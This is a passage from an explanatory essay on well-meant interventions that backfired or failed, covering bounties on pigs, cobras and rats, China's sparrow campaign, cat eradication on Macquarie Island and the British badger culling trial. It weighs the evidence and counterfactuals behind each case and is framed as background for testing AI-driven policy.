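# When well-meant interventions backfire in complex systems, and how to test AI-driven policy for the same risk

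## What it means for an intervention to backfire

An intervention is a change that a government, company or other body makes to a society, economy or ecosystem in the hope of improving it. It backfires when it worsens the outcome its designers wanted to improve, or causes harm of comparable size elsewhere in the same system. In a standard example, Mexico City tried to cut congestion by barring each car from the roads on certain days according to its number plate. The radio programme Freakonomics reported in 2012 that many drivers bought a second car, often an older and less efficient one, and that total driving went up.

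AI could repeat Mexico City's mistake, either as an adviser or as a policy agent. An AI adviser recommends, drafts or assesses policy while people decide. An AI policy agent sets or adjusts an intervention on a population itself, as a ranking algorithm does when it selects what billions of people read. An agent could repeat the mistake quickly and in many places at once. Testing for that risk requires knowing what counts as a backfire, and the term is narrower than casual use suggests.

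### Backfires, side effects and plain failures

Whether an intervention backfired depends on how the outcome compares with what would have happened without it, which researchers call the counterfactual. Comparing before with after is a poor substitute. Suppose a town has 100 cases of a disease one year, runs a campaign against it, and has 130 cases the next. If the town would have had 100 cases without the campaign, the campaign caused 30 and backfired. If it would have had 130 anyway, the campaign wasted money but made nobody ill, so it failed without backfiring. If an epidemic would have brought 160 cases, the campaign prevented 30, even though cases rose from one year to the next.

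If Y₁ is the number of cases with the campaign and Y₀ the number without it, the effect is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody observes both, so researchers have to estimate Y₀ from places or periods without a campaign. It is easy to mistake an existing trend for the effect of an intervention, because authorities tend to act when things are already getting worse. A fish stock that has shrunk for ten years before a reserve opens may well shrink for an eleventh, and people will then blame the reserve for a decline that would have happened anyway.

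A side effect is an unintended effect on something other than the target, and it may be smaller than the benefit. Wikipedia's *Unintended consequences* (2002) gives the example of irrigation, which brings water to crops but can also spread waterborne diseases such as schistosomiasis, an infection with parasitic worms. A few infections alongside a much larger harvest are a side effect. If the disease harms a district about as much as the extra food benefits it, the scheme has backfired, even though the crops grew as planned. Drawing the line therefore requires judging the size of the harm against the benefit, which often means comparing unlike things such as lost health and gained income, and reasonable people can disagree about where it falls.

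### Pigs at Fort Benning

Interventions backfire mostly in complex adaptive systems, which have many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and to interventions. A herd of pigs or a crowd of hunters may well respond this way, whereas a bridge does not behave differently because engineers are repairing it.

In the summer of 2007, Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail because pigs were digging up its land and damaging training equipment. Robert Holtfreter, then a doctoral student at Auburn University, was tracking and trapping the pigs. He estimated the herd at about 1,000 when the bounty began, according to Katherine Wells, who interviewed him for Freakonomics. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing more pigs than that, but Holtfreter's data showed that the herd had grown. The post ended the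 scheme after three years, having spent about $125,000. At $40 a tail, that comes to about 3,100 tails, or three times Holtfreter's first estimate of the herd.

Part of the explanation is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens the first change. The bounty's designers expected a weakening loop, in which more pigs attract more hunting and more hunting leaves fewer pigs. But the post also let hunters use leftovers from its cafeterias as bait. A hunter might shoot three or four of the 15 or 20 pigs that came to eat, and the rest left well fed and went on to breed. A herd shrinks only if hunters remove a larger share of it each year than the herd would grow by without hunting. The bounty increased the share hunters removed, but the bait also made the herd grow faster.

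The harm was also delayed. Tails arrived at once, but the extra litters took months to appear and showed up only in the trapping data. An official watching the tail count would have seen only good news for the first year.

Both pigs and people adapted. Holtfreter said the surviving pigs learned to recognise the sound of tyres on gravel. Some people found easier ways to get tails. Jason Daffin, who ran a meat-processing business near the post, told Wells that callers had asked him for tails. Hunters' forms also recorded implausible numbers of kills in places such as a sandy hilltop where the army drives tanks. Any such trade with pig farms outside the post would be a spillover, an effect on people, places or species that did not receive the intervention. The post's conservation staff said they had no record of any such trade, and its extent is unclear.

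The last concept is the threshold, a level beyond which a system moves to a different state and may not return when the cause goes away. For the pigs, the threshold is a very small population. If there are so few pigs that sows cannot find boars, the herd will die out, and it will stay gone after the hunting stops unless new animals wander in. If hunters stop before that point, each survivor has more food and the herd recovers. So half of a measure does not necessarily produce half of its benefit, and may produce none.

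The bounty clearly failed, but it is less certain than the story suggests that it backfired in the strict sense. A drought was ending in that part of Georgia, so the woods held more food anyway, and Wells reported no comparison with a similar area that had no bounty. The programme called the evidence "a bit murky". The bounty probably did enlarge the herd, given what the pigs were eating, but nobody has separated the effect of the bait from that of the rain.

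### Why planners miss it

The classic account of such surprises is *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 article by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, which gives five reasons for them. The most obvious is ignorance, which Merton did not treat as a simple failing, since people often have to act before they have time to learn more. The second is error, especially the habit of assuming that a measure that worked before will work again. The third, which he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is that people can want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider later effects. Basic values can have the same effect when people feel bound to act whatever the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, whose demand for hard work and thrift produced wealth, which then eroded the thrift.

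His last reason differs from the others because it concerns the people the planner acts on. A public prediction becomes part of the situation and can change it. Marx forecast that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. Workers organised partly in response to this forecast, and their organising slowed the trend. When people adapt in this way, a plan can fail even if the planner knew everything there was to know at the start.

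Unintended consequences are not always unanticipated, as *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones* (2017) argues, following the political scientist Frank de Zwart. Merton wrote "unanticipated", but many later writers have used "unintended" as a synonym. An unintended harm may be one that nobody foresaw, one that officials foresaw and accepted, or one that they were warned about and ignored. The harm at Fort Benning was at least partly anticipated. Wells found that the post's wildlife staff had doubted from the start that a bounty would work, and one of them, Mark Thornton, said of bogus tails that "obviously everybody thinks about that".

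If nobody could have known that an intervention would backfire, only research or a cautious trial would have helped. But if somebody did know, the fault lay in how the decision was made, and a better forecast might have changed nothing. One way to find out which failures were foreseeable is a retrodiction test. A forecaster predicts the results of past interventions whose outcomes the tester already knows. A good score would show that the warning was available, but not that anyone would have acted on it.

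Goodhart's law describes a common kind of failure. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it as an instrument of control. The point applies beyond monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its popular form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The problem comes from using a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. A proxy follows the outcome only because of how people ordinarily behave, and rewarding the proxy changes how they behave. For example, a pig's tail is good evidence of a dead wild pig as long as nobody pays for tails. But a taxidermist near Fort Benning told Wells that a baby pig cost five or ten dollars, so with a bounty of $40 a tail, people could profit by buying pigs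 and turning in their tails.

### The cobras of Delhi and the rats of Hanoi

The best-known story of a backfire is poorly documented. In the story, British officials in colonial Delhi offered a reward for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. When the officials found out and cancelled the reward, the breeders released their snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert used the story for the title of a 2001 book, and economists have talked of the "cobra effect" ever since. Bibek Debroy called the story apocryphal in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), and Le Breton also found little evidence for it in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024).

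The fullest check is Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The society, an Indian conservation group, searched newspapers and official files and found real bounties and a rumour that people bred cobras to collect them. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, began to pay two annas for every venomous snake. Hunters brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. By then the scheme had cost £15,728, and in May 1873 the government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper correspondent reported the breeding allegation but doubted it, because the province had so much scrubland that catchers were unlikely to run out of wild cobras.

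Officials took the idea more seriously than he did. In 1877 the Bombay government opposed higher rewards, arguing that they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, but it cited no case of this happening. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary replied that breeding in captivity was "highly improbable". He thought the rumour probably arose because forest people who found snakes' eggs kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn the reward. Sir Joseph Fayrer, the India Office's senior authority on snakebite and a keen supporter of bounties, wrote in 1891 that "it would never pay to breed poisonous snakes", because they grow too slowly.

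Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. Its evidence is limited because the group wants the term "cobra effect" retired and its files concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal, so they cannot rule out a forgotten scheme in Delhi. But the burden of proof falls on those who tell the story. They would have to show that people bred cobras and that Delhi had more cobras at the end than at the beginning, and there is no evidence of such an increase.

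In 1995 the American historian Michael Vann found about a hundred forms in a file in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence, listing the rats killed in Hanoi each day between April and July 1902. He spent some six years piecing together the explanation from other files, memoirs and medical records in Aix, Marseilles, Paris and Hanoi (Gilbert, 2018, *Interview with Michael G. Vann*).

Hanoi's rat problem began when the French built modern sewers in their quarter, which helped against cholera but also gave brown rats a home free of predators. Bubonic plague was spreading from southern China, and scientists had recently shown that rat fleas carry it. The city first hired Vietnamese catchers to kill the rats in the sewers. They reported 20,114 kills on their best day, 12 June, but the cull had little effect because a single pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 young a year, according to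 Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. So the authorities offered the public one cent for each rat and asked only for the tail, to avoid having thousands of carcasses brought to city hall.

People turned in thousands of tails. Vann told Gilbert that after about three months, the French noticed live rats without tails on the edge of the city, and then discovered villages farming rats for the bounty. Smugglers were also bringing in rats from all over Tonkin (northern Vietnam).

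Archival work supports the story of fraud in Hanoi, unlike the one in Delhi. It is less certain that the bounty increased the number of rats. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious because their money was doing so, yet the same article describes only "no noticeable difference" in rats or plague as the tails piled up. Nobody had a reliable count of living rats, and Vann warns in Franceschini's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that even the daily tally of dead rats and the number of plague cases were guesses. Rats were also still arriving by ship and train, and would presumably have multiplied in the sewers without a bounty. Hanoi is a very good illustration of Goodhart's law, and the bounty probably also backfired in the strict sense, but nobody measured its effect on the rat population.

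A case therefore has to meet three conditions before it can serve as evidence in an argument about policy. The people behind the intervention must have stated a good aim that the result contradicted. Someone must have measured the harm. Someone must also have made a serious attempt to establish the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention, through a randomised trial, a comparison with similar places that went without it, or at least a model that critics have had the chance to challenge. Some of the best-studied cases are still disputed, mostly over the counterfactual, including the removal of cats from Macquarie Island, the culling of badgers in Britain and the US law on conflict minerals. No number of sound cases can establish the base rate, the share of all comparable interventions that backfire, because people retell spectacular failures but not measures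 that quietly worked.

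## Removing a predator: China's sparrows and Macquarie Island's cats

In 1958 China set out to exterminate its sparrows because they ate grain. Forty years later the Australian state of Tasmania began a final drive against the wild cats of Macquarie Island because they ate seabirds. Both complaints were true, but the sparrows also ate insects and the cats also ate rabbits, so each campaign removed a predator as well as a pest.

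### How prey escape

When a predator disappears and its prey multiply as a result, ecologists speak of predator release. The simplest account of it is the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for two species. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, an economic study of the sparrow campaign, apply it to crop insects and the birds that eat them. If x is the number of insects and y the number of birds, then

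dx/dt = rx − αxy

dy/dt = βxy − Dy

The insects multiply at a rate r, and the birds eat them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet, which is measured by α. The birds turn the insects they eat into young at a rate set by β, and die at a rate D. The insect population holds steady only when the number of birds, y, equals r/α, because the birds then eat insects as fast as the insects breed. If people kill a fifth of the birds, the rest eat only four-fifths of the increase, and the insect population starts to grow at a rate of 0.2r. With no birds, it grows at the full rate r. The equations put no limit on this growth, but in a real field hunger, disease or another predator eventually stops it.

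A partial cull tends to correct itself, because the surviving birds have more food and raise more young. Extermination destroys this weakening feedback loop. Even so, when Frank and colleagues ran the model 2,000 times with predator losses of between 1 and 20%, crop damage rose by up to 40%. They had no measurements from China around 1960 to use in the model, so the results show only that large crop losses are plausible.

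The model also applies only if the predator limits the prey population. If food or disease sets the limit, removing the predator changes little. Where the predator does limit the prey, the effect of removing it can spread down the food chain, from cats to rabbits to the plants that rabbits eat. Ecologists call this a trophic cascade.

### The campaign against sparrows

In 1955, while the Chinese government was drafting a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain. He put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate within seven years, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Sparrows were listed only to protect the harvest, while the other three were listed because they spread disease.

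The case for killing sparrows rested on a calculation by scientists in China that each bird ate 4.5 kg of grain a year, so killing a million would feed 60,000 people, according to Down To Earth's *World Sparrow Day 2025* (2025). The calculation left out the insects that sparrows also eat. Sparrows live mostly on grain and other farm produce in winter, but they eat many insects in spring and summer, and insects can make up 70 to 80% of the diet of fledglings.

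Chinese biologists pointed this out before the killing started. The best known of them, Zhu Xi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reminded the government that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects, and had to import sparrows. Zhu also described cities in the United States and Australia that had imported sparrows to control pests. He did not claim to know whether sparrows did more good than harm in China. He asked for more research before anyone decided, but Mao went ahead with the campaign.

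From the spring of 1958, millions of state employees and volunteers tore down sparrows' nests, smashed their eggs and killed their chicks. They shot at the birds with slingshots and beat pots and pans to keep them flying until they dropped from exhaustion. Some sparrows took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy in Beijing, whose staff refused to let the crowd in. People surrounded the embassy and beat drums, and after two days the Poles had to clear away the dead birds with shovels.

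The usual estimate is that people killed about two billion sparrows in 1958 and 1959. VoxDev's *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), which summarises an interview with Shaoda Wang, one of Frank's co-authors, reports that officials had reasons to exaggerate and that researchers treat the number with considerable scepticism. There is less doubt that sparrows became extremely scarce.

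In 1959 people reported swarms of insects in the countryside and trees stripped of leaves in the cities. That November Zhang Jinfu, the Communist Party secretary of the Academy, sent Mao a report on the harms and benefits of sparrows, with data on what they ate. Mao had it passed on to the Academy's scientists, who held two conferences on the question. In March 1960 Mao decided to stop the killing and replace sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests.

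### Estimating the lost harvest

By then China was in the middle of the largest famine on record, which killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. Historians had long suspected that the loss of the sparrows made the famine worse. But the campaign was part of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's programme of forced collectivisation and industrialisation. Much else went wrong with farming in the same years, and the state took too much grain from the villages.

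To isolate the effect of the sparrows, Frank and colleagues needed to compare places that had lost more of them with places that had lost fewer. Nobody had counted sparrows in the 1950s, so they estimated how well each county suited the birds. They applied a standard ecological model to modern sightings from eBird, a database of birdwatchers' records, to find the combinations of soil, altitude, temperature and rainfall in which sparrows live. They then scored each county on how closely it matched. For harvests they used county gazetteers, local histories published in the 1990s by compilers who had no production targets to meet. This gave them 610 rural counties with figures for rice, wheat or both between 1954 and 1965.

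Their main equation is, in slightly simplified notation,

Y_ct = β_t S_c + φ_c + λ_t + ε_ct

Here Y_ct is the harvest of county c in year t, and S_c is the county's sparrow score. The term φ_c accounts for permanent differences between counties, such as soil, and λ_t accounts for anything that affected all counties in a given year, such as a national policy or a bad season everywhere. The error term ε_ct is what remains unexplained. The coefficient β_t measures how much more the harvest had changed since 1957 in counties that suited sparrows than in counties that did not. This difference is the effect of the campaign if harvests in the two kinds of county would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they roughly did before 1958.

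After 1958 they diverged. An increase of one standard deviation in the sparrow score was associated with a fall of 5.3% in rice and 8.7% in wheat between 1958 and 1961. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not fall in the same way, and from 1961 they increased more in areas with higher sparrow scores. This is consistent with insects having caused the damage, although the government also began letting farmers plant sweet potatoes for themselves in 1960.

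The obvious rival explanation is that areas with more sparrows also had the most zealous officials, who would have carried out every harmful policy more thoroughly. Frank and colleagues therefore added controls for communal dining, the purge of "rightists", the slaughter of cattle and the growth of steel production in each province. Adding these and several other controls reduced the rice sample from 421 counties to 260, but the estimated losses for 1960 and 1961 grew. Of the four measures, communal dining raises some concern, because provinces that reported killing more sparrows also had more people eating in communal canteens. The correlation was 0.44, though three provinces account for much of it. This is less serious because the main comparison does not use reported killings.

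Adding up the losses across counties, Frank and colleagues attribute about 23 million tonnes of lost rice and 4 million tonnes of lost wheat to the campaign. That is about a fifth of the shortfall during the famine, or between 13 and 26% under other reasonable assumptions.

Frank and colleagues' estimate of deaths, nearly two million or 6.5% of all deaths in the famine years, is much less secure. Under their alternative assumptions, the share ranges from 1.8% (roughly 550,000 deaths) to 6.7%, so their main estimate is near the top of the range. They also think it unlikely that the loss of the sparrows would have killed so many people without the state's crop quotas. Officials expected harvests to rise where sparrows had been most common, and between 1957 and 1959 the state's share of the crop rose by about three percentage points more in those counties than elsewhere.

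The study has two other weaknesses. Nobody kept systematic records of insect outbreaks, so it measures the start and end of the causal chain but not the insects in between. It may also have mapped the wrong species. Frank and colleagues describe the house sparrow as the dominant species, whereas Down To Earth names the tree sparrow as the campaign's target. The zoologist Salvador (2023) notes that in Asia the tree sparrow lives in towns, while the house sparrow keeps to more natural places. Random errors in the map would tend to make the estimated effect too small, but errors from mapping the wrong species need not be random. Provinces with higher scores did report more sparrows killed per square kilometre, which is some reassurance, though the relationship was loose.

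Despite these doubts, this backfire is much better documented than those involving Delhi's cobras or Hanoi's rats. The campaign was meant to save grain, but the best available comparison indicates that it destroyed far more than it saved.

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island is a strip of nearly 13,000 hectares about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. Sealers and other visitors brought cats there early in the nineteenth century and rabbits in the 1870s. By the early 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, and rabbits were stripping the vegetation. In 1978 the authorities introduced the *Myxoma* virus, which causes the rabbit disease myxomatosis. Rabbit numbers fell to about 20,000, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happens When You Remove the Cats From a Rabbit-Laden Island*, and the plants grew back. The Tasmania Parks and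 Wildlife Service then set out to eradicate the cats and killed the last of them in 2000.

Within a few years the island had about 130,000 rabbits. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, combined rabbit counts with vegetation surveys and satellite images and found rapid damage across the whole island. They blamed this on the removal of the cats, and warned that further conservation work would cost more than A$24 million.

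Dowding, Murphy and colleagues disagreed later the same year in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*. One of them, Keith Springer, worked for the parks service that had removed the cats, so the group had some stake in the question, but their case was serious. Supplies of the virus had become irregular in 1999. The laboratory made its last batch in October 2000, just as the cats disappeared, and the vials expired in April 2002, although staff kept using them until 2006. The rabbits also had plenty to eat after twenty years of regrowth, and several warm autumns may have helped their young survive.

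Dowding and colleagues doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Cats had lived on the island for about 60 years when the rabbits arrived, and the rabbits flourished anyway. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, but 2,000 females could produce nearly 40,000 young in a single season. Research in dry parts of Australia had found that predators can keep rabbit numbers low while rabbits are scarce but lose control once they become numerous. Both teams may therefore be partly right, if the virus made rabbits scarce enough for cats to keep them that way. Dowding and colleagues raised this possibility and said there was no evidence for or against it.

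Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues offered an answer to the historical point in their reply, *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. Early cats had huge numbers of seabirds to eat and could largely ignore the rabbits. By 1997 most of those birds had gone, and rabbits were the cats' main food.

They also obtained new data from the parks service on how many rabbits its staff had infected each year by shooting them with pellets soaked in the virus. They then reran their analysis for 1991 to 2006, treating the virus as almost absent after 2002. The absence of cats was still associated with 46% more rabbits (about 20,000) on one set of counts and 77% more (about 40,000) on the other. They described the effect of the virus as small.

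That description is misleading. On a logarithmic scale, their coefficients are 0.165 for cats and −0.00034 for the virus, but the virus figure is for each rabbit hit. On the first set of counts, about 500 fewer hits a year would therefore raise rabbit numbers as much as removing every cat. The virus result was also statistically significant on only one of the two sets of counts. With only sixteen years of data, and with the cats and the virus disappearing at nearly the same time, no analysis can determine precisely how much each loss contributed to the rise in rabbits.

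Removing the cats probably contributed to the boom but is unlikely to have been the only cause. The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub (2017), an Australian research group, listed the loss of the cats alongside the weakening virus and the regrown vegetation.

It is also doubtful whether the eradication backfired in the strict sense. Its purpose was to save seabirds, and it did. Grey petrels were breeding on the island by May 2000, after an absence of more than 80 years. For the eradication to have backfired, the damage to plants would have to be about as serious as the bird losses it prevented, and removing the cats would have to have caused most of that damage. Bergstrom and colleagues themselves agreed that the cats had to be removed. As for the A$24 million, Dowding and colleagues pointed out that the parks service had planned since 1991 to remove the rabbits and rodents as soon as the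 technology allowed, and that the poison and helicopters would have cost much the same with cats on the island.

### Clearing the island

The parks service began planning that operation in late 2004, and in June 2007 the Tasmanian and federal governments committed A$24.7 million. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, describes what followed. The plan was to drop poisoned bait from helicopters over the entire island in winter, when most of the wildlife was away, and then hunt down any surviving rabbits with dogs.

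The first attempt, in 2010, failed. Low cloud and high winds grounded the helicopters for three weeks at a stretch, and the team gave up after treating about 8% of the island. The bait also killed animals it was not meant for, including birds that fed on poisoned carcasses. The federal environment department ordered a review, which concluded that abandoning the project would do more harm than continuing.

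Before trying again, the team released a second rabbit virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease, in February 2011, which killed an estimated 80 to 90% of the rabbits. The team chose a date that gave the carcasses time to rot before baiting began, so that scavengers would find fewer poisoned rabbits, but did not give the plants time to grow back enough to tempt the surviving rabbits away from the bait. After two complete bait drops that winter, searchers found 0.11 carcasses per hectare, compared with 0.93 on the ground baited in 2010.

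The hunters expected to find more than a hundred surviving rabbits but killed 13. They and their colleagues then walked the island until March 2014, covering more than 92,000 km in all. After that, the service declared that the rabbits, rats and mice were gone. The project cost about A$20 million.

Tussock grasses and large herbs have since spread again, and several species of petrel have returned to breed, some of them from offshore rock stacks that rats had never reached. One native bird, the skua, has declined, as the planners expected, because this large predatory seabird had come to depend on the rabbits that were removed. A shortage of money has limited systematic study of the recovery, so the evidence for insects and spiders in particular is still mostly anecdotal.

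### Bad news and repair

Both authorities had a written warning before they began. In China, Zhu Xi, who was outside the government, objected directly, and Mao overruled him. On Macquarie Island, the parks service acknowledged in its own 1996 plan that rabbits might increase without cats, and it set aside money for the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues found only one sentence to that effect, and argue that managers who took the danger more seriously would have looked for other ways to control rabbits as soon as they knew the virus was running out.

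After things went wrong, the two places handled information very differently. China's harvest figures passed from county to province to Beijing, becoming less accurate along the way because officials at each level had targets to meet. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin still said that harvests were growing steadily and that the campaign had succeeded. On Macquarie Island, staff had counted rabbits on the same plots since 1974. When outside scientists accused the parks service of a costly mistake, the service gave them its virus records, and the scientists thanked it in print for its openness.

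Openness did not make the service act quickly, however. Rabbits had begun to increase by about 2000, but the service did not drop the first bait until ten years later. Mao ended the sparrow campaign four months after Zhang's report. But one man's decision did not fix the rest of the system, and the grain quotas stayed too high until 1961.

The parks service could also act without settling the argument over the cats, because removing the rabbits would work whichever side was right. Springer still rejected Bergstrom's explanation in 2016, but both sides had always agreed that the rabbits should be removed.

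Nature recovered in both places because some of what people had destroyed survived nearby. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, although Frank and colleagues found no formal record of the purchase. Rice and wheat harvests in the affected counties were back to normal by about 1965. Almost all the extra deaths had occurred in 1960, the year Mao took sparrows off the list.

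## Badger culling against cattle tuberculosis in Britain

Bovine tuberculosis is a bacterial disease of cattle that also infects badgers, which can pass it back to cattle. Between 1975 and 1997 British governments killed badgers to protect cattle, without good evidence that this worked. In 1997 a scientific review led by the zoologist John Krebs recommended a large experiment to find out, and the government ran one. Unlike the sparrow campaign and Macquarie Island, this case therefore has a randomised comparison with places where nobody intervened. The results showed fewer infected herds where people had killed badgers and more in neighbouring areas. Twenty years later, statisticians still disagree about whether either effect was real.

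### The trial

The Randomised Badger Culling Trial ran from 1998 to 2005 in parts of England where cattle tuberculosis was common, and cost about £49 million. *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling Trial* (Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly, 2024) describes a design with 30 areas of about 100 square km each, at least 3 km apart, grouped into ten triplets. Within each triplet, a random draw decided which area received which treatment. In the "proactive" area, staff killed as many badgers as they could and came back about once a year to keep numbers down. In the "reactive" area, they killed badgers only around farms where cattle had already caught the disease. In the remaining area, they surveyed the badgers but killed none.

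The main outcome was the number of confirmed herd breakdowns. A breakdown begins when an animal in a herd tests positive. It counts as confirmed if inspectors then find typical lesions in the carcass or grow the bacterium from it. The scientists chose their method of analysis before the data came in, and an outside statistician audited it.

In 2003 an interim analysis found more breakdowns in the reactive areas than in the areas without culling, and the government suspended reactive culling. If that finding was correct, reactive culling backfired by increasing the disease in the areas it was meant to protect. Because the culling ended early, there is little data on reactive culling, and every later analysis has dealt with proactive culling.

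A team led by the statistician Christl Donnelly published the results for proactive culling in 2006. Confirmed breakdowns were about 19% lower inside the culled areas than in the areas without culling. On land up to 2 km outside the boundary, they were about 29% higher than on the land around the unculled areas. Nobody had culled badgers there, so this was a spillover, which the team could detect only because it had counted breakdowns beyond the boundary. Whether proactive culling backfired depends on whether the harm outside was real and how it compares with the benefit inside.

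### How killing badgers could spread the disease

Badgers live in social groups, each with its own territory. The proposed explanation for the harm, called perturbation, is that culling breaks up these groups, and the survivors then range further and meet more cattle and more unfamiliar badgers. Researchers who followed up the reactive culls found that the remaining badgers ranged more widely, mixed more and were more often infected. They estimated that each infected badger could reach more herds.

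On this account, the risk to cattle depends on the number of badgers multiplied by the risk each one poses. The proactive culls aimed to remove about 70% of the badgers. In the middle of a culled area, each survivor would have to pose more than three times its previous risk to cancel the benefit. Just outside the boundary there are about as many badgers as before, so any increase in the risk from each one raises the total risk to cattle. A reactive cull is small, so most of the badgers it disturbs live near its edge.

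The timing fits too. Mills and colleagues reported that the harm outside was worst between the first and second culls, then declined. Earlier researchers estimated that culling did more good than harm overall, inside and outside combined, from the fourth annual cull onwards. They suggested that repeated culling had left few badgers to move around and that the survivors had settled into a new pattern. A cull that stops after a year could therefore be worse than no cull. The benefit inside was also larger further from the boundary. After the trial, the difference between the outer areas disappeared.

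These patterns make perturbation plausible, but most of them come from the same herds in the same trial. If the 2006 estimate for the outer land was partly due to chance, the pattern in its timing may be too.

### How large a cull would have to be

The balance between benefit and harm depends on the size of the cull, because a large area has less boundary for its size than a small one. Suppose that a cull covers a circle of radius R km, and that cattle and breakdowns would be equally common everywhere without it. The culled circle, or core, covers πR² square km. The ring of land within 2 km of it covers π(R + 2)² − πR², which simplifies to 4π(R + 1). So

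ring ÷ core = 4(R + 1) ÷ R²

A circular cull area of 100 square km has a radius of 5.64 km, and the ring around it covers slightly more than 83 square km. For every 100 breakdowns expected in the core, about 83 would be expected in the ring. On the original estimates, culling prevents 18.7 breakdowns in the core and increases those in the ring by 28.8%, or about 24. The cull therefore causes about five more breakdowns than it prevents.

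The two effects balance when the ring holds 0.65 (18.7 ÷ 28.8) times as many expected breakdowns as the core, which happens at a radius of about 7 km and an area of about 155 square km. A cull must cover more than this to prevent more breakdowns than it causes. A circle is the most favourable case, because every other shape has a longer boundary for the same area. England required at least 150 square km when it began licensing farmers' groups to cull in 2013, but later lowered the minimum to 100 (Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues, 2025, *Bovine TB strategy review update*).

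However, in the real trial areas, breakdowns were less common in the rings than in the cores. *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* (Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues, 2024) reprints the original figures for each area. The ten places without culling had 478 confirmed breakdowns in the cores and 263 in the rings, or 0.55 times as many. Herds were sparser in the rings and had a lower rate of breakdowns. With 55 expected breakdowns in the ring instead of 83, culling causes about 16 breakdowns for every 19 it prevents, so it does slightly more good than harm. The trial scientists also found what Godfray and colleagues describe as a small overall benefit.

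The uncertainty is much larger than either difference. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the ring runs from 5.0% to 57.9%. Even if the original method was right, a cull of 100 square km in the circular example could cause from 4 to 48 extra breakdowns while preventing about 19.

### Counts and rates

Torgerson and colleagues think it was wrong. The raw figures show why the choice of method matters so much. The rings around the culled areas had 307 breakdowns, 17% more than the 263 around the unculled areas, but they also had more herds, 953 against 898. Adjusted for the number of herds and the length of time in each triplet, the rates were 6.6 and 6.2 breakdowns per 100 herds per year, a difference of only 7%. The rate was higher next to the culled area in five triplets and lower in the other five. The overall difference disappears if one triplet is left out, in which the rate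 next to the culled area was more than double the rate next to the unculled area.

Crude rates can mislead, because some areas had more of the disease before the trial began. The original team adjusted for this with a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events. In simplified notation, its model was

log μ = a + τC + θ log B + γ log H

Here μ is the expected number of breakdowns in an area, and a is a separate constant for each triplet. C is 1 if the area had a cull and 0 otherwise. B is the number of herds at the start, and H is the number of breakdowns in the three years before. The coefficient τ measures the effect of culling, which as a percentage is 100(e^τ − 1).

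The dispute is mostly about θ, the exponent that relates the number of breakdowns to the number of herds. If θ is 1, doubling the herds doubles the breakdowns. The original team estimated θ from the data and got 0.10 for the rings, which means that doubling the herds adds only 7% to the breakdowns. Torgerson and colleagues consider this biologically implausible and prefer to fix θ at 1, so that the model compares rates instead of counts. Doing so with a quasi-Poisson model cuts the estimated increase in breakdowns in the ring from 28.8% to 9.8%. The interval runs from −18.9% to 48.7%, so culling might have reduced breakdowns there or increased them by about half.

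The estimate fell because θ went from 0.10 to 1, although the model's name suggests that the quasi-Poisson adjustment was responsible. An ordinary Poisson model assumes that counts vary only as much as independent random events would. Cattle disease comes in clusters, so counts often vary more. A quasi-Poisson model adjusts the interval for this extra variation without changing the central estimate.

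The low value of θ is more plausible than it looks, because the model also includes H, and areas with more herds tend to have had more breakdowns in the past. H may therefore explain much of the variation that one would expect B to explain. Mills and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original trial, defend the earlier model partly by arguing that fixing θ at 1 imposes an assumption that the data may not support. They add that a quasi-Poisson model rules out many of the usual checks of model fit.

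The same choice also lowers the estimated reduction in breakdowns inside the culled areas from 18.7% to 13.6%, and the interval for the lower estimate includes zero. Since the harm shrinks more than this benefit, the break-even area for a circular cull falls from about 155 to 42 square km. The table shows the net change in breakdowns for every 100 expected in the core, again assuming equal density.

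| Area of cull | Original estimates | Quasi-Poisson with θ fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 square km | 17 more | 1 fewer |
| 100 square km | 5 more | 5 fewer |
| 300 square km | 6 fewer | 9 fewer |

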